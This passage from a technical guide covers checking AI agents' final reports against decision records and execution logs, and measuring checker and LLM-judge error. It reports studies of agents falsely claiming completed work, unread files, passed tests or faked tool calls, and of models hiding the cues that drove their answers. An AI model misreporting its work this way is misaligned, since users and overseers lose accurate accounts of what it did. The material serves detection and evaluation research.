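Edits can also disrupt a model by looking strange. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced single reasoning steps with irrelevant facts from the same field, rewritten in the model's style. They measured the effect as the drop in the original answer's natural log probability, so a drop of s makes that answer eˢ times less likely. Drops below 0.5 typically meant the model had ignored or corrected the new step, while drops above 8 typically came with incoherent text, so a very large effect can be a sign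 of a bad edit.

As a check, Swaroop and colleagues also cut off the reasoning before a given step, which requires no invented text. They tested a version of Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned only on final answers. On school mathematics problems, the average drop was 1.16 when they replaced steps and 3.95 when they cut off the reasoning. On yes/no questions that combine several facts, the drops were only 0.07 and 0.21. Both methods suggest that the model relied on its written steps much more in mathematics. Cutting off the reasoning also removes everything after the cut, so it can't isolate a single fact such as the number of days.

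### Hidden cues

An intervention on the evidence can't identify a cause that the agent never wrote down. Hidden-cue tests look for such causes by adding something to the input that shouldn't matter, such as a hint about the answer. They count how often the answer moves toward the hint and how often the model's reasoning mentions it:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all changed answers

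In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on models that reason before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In Arcuschin and colleagues' 2026 loan test, where the cue was the applicant's religion, the comparable rate was 12.4%.

These rates also need a control because some answers would have changed without the cue, and a faithful explanation need not mention a cue that had no effect. If 10 of 100 decisions change when the cue is added and 6 of 100 change on a rerun without it, the cue probably caused only about four of the ten changes. A disclosure rate of 40% could then mean that the explanations mentioned the cue every time it affected the decision. The rate is most informative when adding the cue changes many more decisions than a rerun does.

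To test the effect of the refund agent's account flag, the team takes real past orders, makes two copies of each that differ only in the flag, and runs both copies several times. If the flag lowers the approval rate but rarely appears in the stated reasons, the agent is using the flag, usually without disclosing it. The team can repeat the test for other fields that the policy gives no role, such as the customer's name or postcode, but it won't detect the influence of fields it doesn't vary.

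## Checking the final message against the decision and the log

An agent's final message can misstate what the agent decided or what it did. A checker compares the message with the decision record to find misstated decisions, and with the execution log to find misstated actions. A message can match the decision record and still contradict the log, because agents don't always carry out their decisions.

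### A refund the agent approved but never paid

Suppose the refund agent approves a $40 refund and calls the payment tool, which returns an error. The agent then writes "We have refunded $40 to your card". The message matches the decision, but the customer gets no money.

| Decision | Execution log | Message | Matches the decision | Matches the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | $40 paid | "We have refunded $40" | Yes | Yes |
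| Approve | Payment failed | "We have refunded $40" | Yes | No |
| Approve | Payment failed | "We approved the refund, but the payment failed" | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse | $40 paid by mistake | "We have refunded $40" | No | Yes |
| Refuse | No payment | "We have refunded $40" | No | No |

A score like Copa's, which ignores the log, could not distinguish the first two rows.

Comparing the message with the decision is fairly easy if the agent records its decision in fixed fields, such as the action, the amount and the reason. A language model fills in the same fields from the message alone, and code compares the two sets. The model should not see the decision record, because it might then interpret an ambiguous sentence to match the record.

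Some evidence suggests that reports follow the agent's intentions when its actions differ from them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. They reduced each plan, log and closing report to a sequence of six broad action types, such as reading, writing and executing. With R for the report, P for the plan, L for the log, and LCS for the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in order, they calculated:

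repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If it reports an edit and a test run, its whole report fits the plan but only half fits the log, so repair is 0.5. Across 2,327 sessions, median repair was zero, but repair tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (Spearman's ρ = 0.55). The measure is coarse because a typical report had only four claims, and because a text search run from the command line counts as "executing" just as a test does.

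### Matching claims to log entries

The comparison with the log takes five steps:

1. Collect what the agent told the user. For a coding agent, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also includes commit messages, descriptions of proposed changes and any documentation the agent wrote.
2. Split the text into single claims about actions, results and scope.
3. For each claim, find the log entries that concern the same object, in the same version and at the right time.
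4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Read the log for errors, skipped work and irreversible actions that the user needs to know about. Mark any that the message leaves out as undisclosed gaps.

Here is the procedure applied to an invented message from the refund agent:

| Claim in the message | Type | Log | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I looked up your order" | Action | Order lookup, successful | Supported |
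| "The refund has reached your card" | Result | Payment call returned "pending" | Unsupported |
| "I checked all three items" | Scope | Lookups for two of the three items | Contradicted |
| "I did not change your address" | Action not taken | No call that edits the address | Supported |
| Nothing about a return label | None | Label request failed | Undisclosed gap |

The second row shows why the checker needs the result of a tool call as well as the call itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported that all tests had passed, although every command in its log was a text search over the test files. Another agent reported creating a proposed code change, but its log contained only commands that inspected existing work.

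A missing log entry contradicts a claim only if the log is complete. If the agent delegates work to subagents (other agents it starts itself), the checker needs their logs too. The agent must also be unable to write to the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

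### OverclaimBench and files the agent never opened

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, tests claims about scope. Each of its five tasks asks an agent to review a set of files and write a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a release decision for a payments service (221 files)
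- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files)

The prompts also asked the agents to describe how they had scoped the review. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

Ordinary code measures which files an agent read. It converts every line to lowercase, strips the punctuation and extra spaces, and keeps only lines that occur in a single file. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in a tool result that the agent or a subagent received:

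file coverage = files touched / files scored

A filename or a command in the log doesn't by itself show that the model read a file. One agent compiled all 221 files of the payments service, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent never read 85 of them.

The agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the reports from those runs, using each report and the list of that run's touched and untouched files.

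| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The last two groups make up the 80.4% of incomplete runs that Smyth and colleagues call misleading. They amount to 54.6% of all runs.

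In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. Other messages misled more subtly, by omission. Gemini, for example, wrote that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" in the backlog after opening 24 of their 519 files. The agents could always have reported honestly. In another run, Claude Opus 5 listed how many proofs it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread ones in one folder the main gap in its review.

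| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: false claim of full review | Incomplete runs: misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 18.7% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 1.9% | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 65.9% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0% | 39.7% | 56.4% | 96.2% |
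| GPT-5.6-terra | 18.0% | 56.1% | 34.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 37.3% | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 8.3% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 22.4% | 62.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 8.8% | 73.7% | 82.5% |

Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 are equally honest when a team counts both explicit false claims and undisclosed gaps. If the team counted only explicit false claims, Grok-4.6 would look like the most honest model by far.

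The coverage measure counts a whole file as read if the agent read just one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs. Only 57% of the lines had reached the model, but the benchmark still counts that run as complete. The true share of false claims about reading is therefore probably higher than the measured share.

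But these rates don't describe ordinary agent work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, deeply nested sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Running out of space can't explain the unread files, at least for the eight proprietary models, because even the largest task used only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

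### Missed defects and delegated reviews

Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Before the runs, the researchers listed every line needed to identify each defect. An LLM judge then checked which defects the reports mentioned.

| Run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
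| Incomplete, false claim of full review | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, partly because many of their reports came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to find. These figures therefore don't show that a false claim makes a review worse. Agents missed defects mostly because they hadn't read the relevant code. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. With an honest report, however, the user knows that someone still needs to check the remaining files.

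A log can show that an agent read a file, but not that it checked the contents. Some models, given a single faulty proof, restated the faulty step correctly and certified the proof. They reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. A checker has to compare the report with the proof itself to find this error.

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six models 1,200 times, prohibiting subagents in 600 runs and requiring them in the other 600. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and the number of those with misleading reports from 276 to 183. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but this may not mean that delegation makes agents less honest. The two percentages are hard to compare because the reviews that stay incomplete despite delegation may involve a different mix of models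 and tasks.

### Unfaithful claims in real work reports

OverclaimBench uses invented tasks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real ones from SWE-chat. To find out what kinds of false or unsupported claims agents make, they began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They compared each claim with the records and sorted 339 of them into four categories:

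| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items, but the folder contained 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It called production "deployed and healthy", but the health result was for the previous version |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | It reported "Done" after sending the finished changes to the wrong repository |
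| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component for a silent player without a test that isolated the component |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories. Two authors coded the claims independently, and their average Cohen's κ across the 11 subtypes was 0.757 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

The 69.3% is a share of the problems that users noticed and agents admitted. Users easily notice when a feature still doesn't work, but they may never notice a wrong explanation of why it works, so the true mix of errors could be quite different.

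Many of these claims accompanied real work. For example, the agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. A checker that looked only for a successful push would have accepted the report, so the third step of the procedure requires the right object and version.

To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports, one per session. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained two or more. One author labeled the claims using the conversation and tool records from before the report, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established, but not merely because no test had been run.

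Verification is weaker than independent labeling because the second person starts from the first person's answer. The 37.24% could also be too low because the researchers included reports with unresolved claims in the total but did not count those claims as unfaithful. SWE-chat covers developers who chose to publish their sessions from public repositories, so the rate at a typical company may differ.

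A narrower definition gives a lower rate. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build, extend or improve other agents. The researchers looked only for claims of completion that the coding agent's records contradicted, and found them in 9 of 61 final reports, or about 15%. The records did not contradict any report that admitted partial failure. AI agents assigned these labels and the researchers reviewed them.

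### A detector that checks each claim

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the records that precede it. It identifies the checkable claims, labels each as faithful or unfaithful, and gives evidence for the label. The four categories guide what it looks for. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Both methods used only records from before the report, which excluded the user's later complaint.

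| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Faithful claims are much more common and easier to classify, so the 88.91% F1 for unfaithful claims is a better guide to how well the detector finds problems. The evaluation covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply that about 484 claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of these and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful claims.

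In one report, an agent claimed that a list had infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, but the simple question did not. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. An agent reported that installing software packages had created a certain file, as that command normally does. FaithDetector rejected the claim because nobody had checked that the file existed.

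FaithDetector performs much better than the simple question, but it is unclear why. Unlike the simple question, it uses the categories and also works through the claims one by one, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the categories. A team could start by asking a model to list every claim and cite the log entry that supports it, since that doesn't require any categories.

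### Omission and the length of a summary

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich approached the same SWE-chat sessions from the other direction. They started with the log and measured how much of it the final report left out:

omission = 1 − (log entries that a claim matches / all log entries)

In September 2026 they reported a mean omission of 0.906, which means that on average the reports mentioned less than a tenth of what the agents did. The mean covers the 5,115 of 5,851 sessions that had a log and a usable report.

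Much of this number results from matching each claim to at most one log entry. If an agent looks up 12 orders and writes "I looked up all 12 orders", the claim matches one lookup and the other 11 count as omitted. Omission is then 0.92, even though the sentence covers everything the agent did.

The typical session had 59 actions and four claims. With at most one match per claim, the lowest possible omission for such a session is:

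1 − 4/59 = 0.932

This is higher than the reported mean, which some sessions with short logs lowered. The score therefore mostly measures how short reports are compared with logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. They also had a model reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone. It reached an F1 of only 0.20, but a low score is also hard to avoid on this test when a few sentences summarize dozens of actions.

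A good summary has to leave things out. A customer asking about a refund doesn't need a list of database lookups, but does need to know if the agent charged the card by mistake. Leaving out either one changes the score by the same amount. This may be why omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

A more useful measure would apply the coverage formula for evidence to the message, counting only the facts the user needs to know. For a coding agent, these might be failed commands, skipped tests, unread files and irreversible actions. The list would usually be short. In SWE-chat, only 1,148 of the 355,942 tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Code can find these commands, and a reviewer or an LLM judge can check whether the message mentions them.

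Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also estimated how many claims the logs did not support, but they draw no conclusions from that estimate because a hand check showed that their LLM judge was too lenient.

### MCAIR: reading the model's internal activity

The methods so far compare texts and records. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, instead look for signs of a false completion report in the numbers that a model computes while it works. At each step of a task, they save the model's hidden state, which is the vector that one layer of the network produces for the last token of the input. They combine the states from the first step (h₁), the few steps before the report (h_recent, a weighted average) and the last step (h_T), and a simple classifier called a probe turns them into a risk score:

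risk = σ(w · [h₁; h_recent; h_T] + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labeled runs. During a task, the software uses the current step in place of the last one, so it can calculate the risk before the agent writes its report. If the risk exceeds 0.5, the software prompts the agent to review its evidence and disclose any failures.

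Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 runs from three open models. In some tasks, a broken tool or a missing file made the request impossible to complete as specified. The researchers read the agents' reports on these tasks and labeled a run unfaithful if its report presented the task as complete. The other tasks were solvable. For these, the data include only successful runs, and all of them are labeled faithful.

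| Agent | MCAIR, F1 | Best LLM judge, F1 | MCAIR, AUROC | Best LLM judge, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.791 | 0.766 | 0.923 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.909 | 0.825 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.786 | 0.702 | 0.934 | 0.838 |

The judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are much weaker than current models, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat the best judges available now.

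The mix of tasks in the data also makes detection easier. Every unfaithful run comes from an impossible task, while 1,431 of the 2,270 faithful runs come from solvable ones. A detector that only recognized impossible tasks would flag all 940 unfaithful runs and 839 honest failure reports, for an F1 of 0.69 and an AUROC of about 0.82. MCAIR does better than that, so it probably detects something about the report as well, but the baseline for its AUROC is closer to 0.82 than to the usual 0.5. For two of the three models, removing the first step from the probe's input lowered F1 more than removing the last one did, which would make sense if the probe relies partly on the kind of task.

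With a neutral prompt, the corrections lowered the share of unfaithful reports from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. Telling the agents to report failures honestly, without the probe, lowered the rates to 33.1% and 37.7%. Using both the instruction and the probe lowered them to 9.8% and 14.0%. The main comparison did not include agents that had to review their evidence in every run regardless of risk, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the probe and how much from the review.

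MCAIR requires access to the model's hidden states at every step, which teams usually can't get unless they run an open model on their own servers instead of using a commercial model through the vendor's interface. It also requires labeled runs to train a separate probe for each model. Xu and colleagues used more than 1,000 runs per model. For most teams, an honesty instruction and a check against the log are much easier to set up.

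### Figures in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety test results. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work.

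The joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) includes a test that asks a model to summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to a summary of the card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), 65.2% of the older Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 still misled the reader in 75.5% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. A failing test leaves an error message in the session for the model to report, but an unopened file doesn't, so the model has to compare what it read with what the user asked for. A low rate on the first evaluation is therefore little assurance that a model's claims about how much it reviewed are accurate.

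Training against one kind of false claim may not remove the others either. OpenAI attributed its earlier o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

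Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover many kinds of misbehavior, so the count doesn't show how much false claims of completion fell, if at all.

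## Measuring how often the check itself is wrong

Yang and colleagues' detector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and EVIDENT's judge disagreed with people on about one run in eleven. We know these rates only because the researchers also labeled cases by hand. Another team's agent will make different mistakes and keep different records, so each team has to measure how often its own checks are wrong.

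### Labeling a sample by hand

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of real cases before looking at the checker's scores.
2. Write one yes/no question for each link, such as "Do the inputs support every statement in the evidence?", with rules for borderline cases.
3. Have two people label every case independently. They see the agent's texts and the records but not the checker's verdicts.
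4. Measure how often the two people agree. Then settle the disagreements, and write down the reasons.
5. Run the checker on the same cases and calculate two rates for each link:

detection rate = faulty cases flagged / all faulty cases

false-alarm rate = sound cases flagged / all sound cases

Both rates are necessary. If 5% of cases are faulty, a checker that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

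Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used a similar procedure for customer service agents in simulated airline and retail tasks. Two people labeled 120 of 2,160 conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. For each conversation, they judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right choice about changing the customer's data.

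An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations, but it agreed with people on how the request was handled only 58% of the time. Im reports a "false pass" figure of 39.9%, the share of all conversations that people marked as failures and the judge passed. People marked about 43% of conversations as failures, so the judge passed about 92% of the faulty ones (0.399 / 0.432), a detection rate of only about 8%. Its false-alarm rate was about 3%. The judge also passed all 11 labeled conversations in which the agent had changed data when it should not have.

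The two annotators agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (κ = 0.69). They agreed much less on whether it had complied with policy (κ = 0.31), even after a meeting to align their criteria. No automatic evaluator judged policy compliance better than a rule that marked every conversation as compliant. When annotators disagree this much, a team should clarify the question before concluding that the checker is at fault.

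Random samples also contain few faults. If 14% of cases are faulty, a sample of 200 has about 28 faulty cases. If a checker catches 80% of those, its detection rate across all faulty cases is between roughly 65% and 95%.

### Planting faults

The team can get more errors to test the checks on, without more labeling, by planting them. It takes cases that the annotators marked as sound, makes one edit to each that introduces an error, and runs every check on both versions.

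Suppose the refund agent's records read "Delivery 9 March; return request 12 April; lamp cracked; limit 30 days". The filter for keyword recall keeps nine of these words. Here is how recall responds to edits of sound evidence:

| Edit | Evidence | Keyword recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | The lamp arrived cracked. The return request came 34 days after delivery. | 0.67 |
| Negation | The lamp did not arrive cracked. The return request came 34 days after delivery. | 0.67 |
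| Changed number | The lamp arrived cracked. The return request came 24 days after delivery. | 0.67 |
| Swapped name | The kettle arrived cracked. The return request came 34 days after delivery. | 0.56 |
| Omission | The return request came 34 days after delivery. | 0.44 |
| Harmless rewording | It arrived cracked. The return request came 34 days after delivery. | 0.56 |

Recall doesn't detect the negation or the changed number. Replacing "lamp" with "kettle" lowers recall by the same amount as replacing "lamp" with the pronoun "it", so a threshold that catches the swapped name also flags a sound text. The test needs to include harmless edits to reveal this. For the other links, the team can change "refuse" to "approve" in the decision, or add to the message a payment that isn't in the log.

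Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a careful version of this test. They took 48 internet standards that later standards had replaced. Each planted fault was an answer citing the old standard after its replacement, and they matched it with three correct answers:

- one that cites the new standard
- one that cites the old standard on a date before its replacement
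- one that cites a different old standard, which a newer one had updated but not replaced

A judge that objects to every old document would catch all the faults but also flag the second and third answers. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason. This matters because judges often object for other reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 answers that correctly cited the new standard, but never called the new standard out of date.

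Planted faults can be easier to catch than natural ones because the edit leaves the surrounding text unchanged. If someone changes "34 days, past the 30-day limit" to "24 days, past the 30-day limit", the sentence contradicts itself, and a checker can catch the error without opening the records. An agent that miscounts the days would probably write "within the limit", which is consistent with its mistake. Crude edits can also be easier to catch because they change the subject. Sinha's detector, for example, handled swapped answers almost perfectly but did poorly on models' natural errors.

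A checker that misses planted numbers will probably miss natural ones too, but catching planted numbers is weaker evidence that it will catch natural ones. The team should report the two detection rates separately.

### The judge that credited 37 unsupported claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an LLM judge to decide whether logs supported coding agents' claims. To check it, they hand-coded 99 claims with the judge's verdicts hidden:

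| Hand coding | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The judge and the hand coding agreed on 55 claims. Cohen's κ removes the agreement that random labels in these proportions would produce:

observed agreement = (29 + 26) / 99 = 0.556

chance agreement = (66/99) × (36/99) + (33/99) × (63/99) = 0.455

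κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

The judge was also more likely to accept an unsupported claim than to reject a supported one. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims hand-labeled as unsupported and rejected only 7 of the 36 labeled as supported. The comparison used one set of hand labels, so an unusually strict coder could account for part of the difference between these error rates.

The researchers stratified the sample by the judge's verdict, choosing how many claims to draw from each verdict group. This lets them estimate how often each verdict is wrong. Hand coding found 37 of the 66 accepted claims unsupported (56%) and 26 of the 33 rejected ones (79%). The judge therefore rejected 26 of the 63 unsupported claims in the sample, or 41%, but its detection rate across the full set may differ because the mix of verdicts there need not match the sample's.

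Suppose the judge accepts 90% of all claims. The share of claims that are unsupported would then be:

0.90 × 37/66 + 0.10 × 26/33 = 0.583

The judge would correctly reject only 0.079 of all claims, so its detection rate would be 0.079 / 0.583, or about 14%. Stratified samples are still useful because they can include more of the rare cases, but the team needs to record how many cases each group contains and weight the results accordingly. Im did this for the 120 conversations.

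Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich handled the judge's failure well. They set its verdicts aside. They also tested the model that extracted agents' plans against a minimum F1 of 0.75, chosen beforehand, and kept the results that relied on it because it scored 0.81.

### Biases that affect judgments of support

A judge can rely too heavily on a record that looks official. In a second part of their test, Shah and colleagues gave the judges a list of which standards had replaced which, but removed half the entries. For a missing entry, the list described the old standard as still in force. The judges could also read both documents. These are the catches on the 24 faults with missing entries:

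| Judge | Documents only | Incomplete list added | List with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The warning helped but also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 standards that a newer standard had only updated, compared with none without it. This bias suggests that a judge checking the refund agent might pass a wrong refusal if the policy summary in its prompt omits the 60-day limit for damaged items, even when the prompt also includes the full policy.

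A plausible explanation can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that read both text and images. Adding an explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 percentage points on average, and deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often when they came with explanations, so a team can't assume that its judge has this bias.

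Confident wording has a similar effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate answer sound more assertive shifted the probability of a verdict in its favor by 0.04 to 0.11 with a baseline prompt. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found the same tendency in a model that was answering questions instead of judging. A false note raised the model's error rate by 16 to 27 percentage points more when it was worded assertively than when it was hedged.

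Access to evidence doesn't remove these biases. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges with web tools found the same facts when the prompt suggested a fault, but interpreted them less favorably. A team should therefore give the judge one claim and the relevant records, leave out the agent's arguments for the claim, and avoid hinting at the expected verdict.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on requirements that code can check, such as whether a program passes a test:

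self-preference ratio = false passes on the judge's own failures / false passes on unrelated models' failures

The ratio compares two rates, so a value of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tasks, it was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, but its few errors were heavily concentrated on its own work. On a test of following instructions, most judges' ratios were close to 1, and a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

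Some apparent self-preference is due to question difficulty. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognize a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran earlier experiments, replacing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The experiments used mostly older models and had judges choose between two answers, so they don't settle how large the effect is when a current judge checks single claims.

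Hand labels are needed to show whether a judge's scores are biased, though using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to score five agents, one of which was based on the same model. It ranked that agent first, with 95.1 points out of 100 compared with 80.6 for GPT-5. These scores alone can't establish whether the lead is real.

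### Choosing a threshold from costs

A checker that gives scores needs a threshold for flagging a case. Lowering the bar for a flag catches more faults and raises more false alarms, so the right choice depends on what each error costs:

cost per case = r × (1 − D) × M + (1 − r) × F × A

Here r is the share of faulty cases, D the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 cases are faulty and each miss costs $40. These are the total costs for three invented thresholds:

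| Threshold | Detection | False alarms | Cost if A = $2 | Cost if A = $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags few cases | 60% | 2% | $1,636 | $1,690 |
| Flags more cases | 80% | 10% | $980 | $1,250 |
| Flags many cases | 95% | 40% | $920 | $2,000 |

If a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm for $2, the shop should flag many cases. At $5, the middle threshold is best. If a false alarm still cost $5 but only 20 cases in 1,000 were faulty, the first threshold would be cheapest, with a total cost of $418. The best threshold therefore depends on the share of faulty cases as well as the two costs. A fixed threshold, such as the similarity of 0.65 that Li and colleagues used, also implies a trade-off between the two errors, even if nobody has calculated it.

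For judges that answer only yes or no, the same trade-off depends on their instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge that Im tested, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the conversations that people considered correct.

The team should choose the threshold on one part of the labeled sample and measure the two rates on the rest. If it uses the same cases for both, the rates will look better than they are, because the team will have picked the threshold that happened to suit those cases.

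### Correcting a measured rate

The share of cases a checker flags is not the share that are faulty. It includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

flagged share = r × D + (1 − r) × F

Solving for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

r = (flagged share − F) / (D − F)

If a checker that catches 80% of faulty cases and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones flags 20% of all cases, the estimated true fault rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%. In 1,000 cases, about 143 would be faulty, and the checker would flag 114 of them. It would also flag 86 of the 857 sound cases, so 57% of its 200 flags would be real faults.

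The estimate also inherits the uncertainty in D and F. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. Without their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is approximately:

√[ flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / n + r² × D(1 − D) / m₁ + (1 − r)² × F(1 − F) / m₀ ] / (D − F)

Suppose the checker has scored n = 1,000 cases, and people have labeled m₁ = 100 faulty cases and m₀ = 100 sound ones. The 95% interval for the 14% estimate then runs from about 6% to 22%. Most of this width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, about three-quarters should go to sound cases here.

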